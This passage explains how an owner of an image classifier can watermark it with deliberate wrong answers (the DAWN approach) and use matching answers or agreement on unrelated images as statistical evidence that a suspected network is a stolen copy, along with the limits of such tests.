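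Suppose the owner recorded ten wrong answers on a task with ten classes, and a suspected copy repeats seven of them. If an independent network had a one-in-ten chance of giving each of those answers, it would repeat seven or more only about once in 110,000 cases. But the owner has to choose the wrong answers carefully, because if other networks tend to make the same mistakes, such as by confusing two similar birds, matching answers are much weaker evidence.

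Atli and colleagues report that DAWN can mark copies made with the Knockoff method, so it can work even when the query images are unrelated to the domain. Labeling a bus "surprise" instead of "happiness" does no harm to a customer who wants to classify faces. Unfamiliar queries would therefore be a good place for the watermark, if the owner can identify them. Wrong answers to honest customers are harder to justify, and Atli and colleagues point out that they may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection.

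The owner's records might be useful even without deliberate mistakes. A copy trained on a target's answers to millions of unrelated photographs should agree with those answers more often than an independent network would, because the photographs have no correct class that would lead the target and the independent network to the same label. To use this as evidence, the owner would first have to measure how often independently trained networks agree on such photographs. They could agree fairly often, since networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained separately gave the same labels to many images with no correct class.

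All of these tests require the owner to find the copy and query it. A company that uses a copied classifier only internally would probably never be found out. Atli and colleagues still recommend further research on watermarks, because anyone who wants to sell a copy has to let other people query it.
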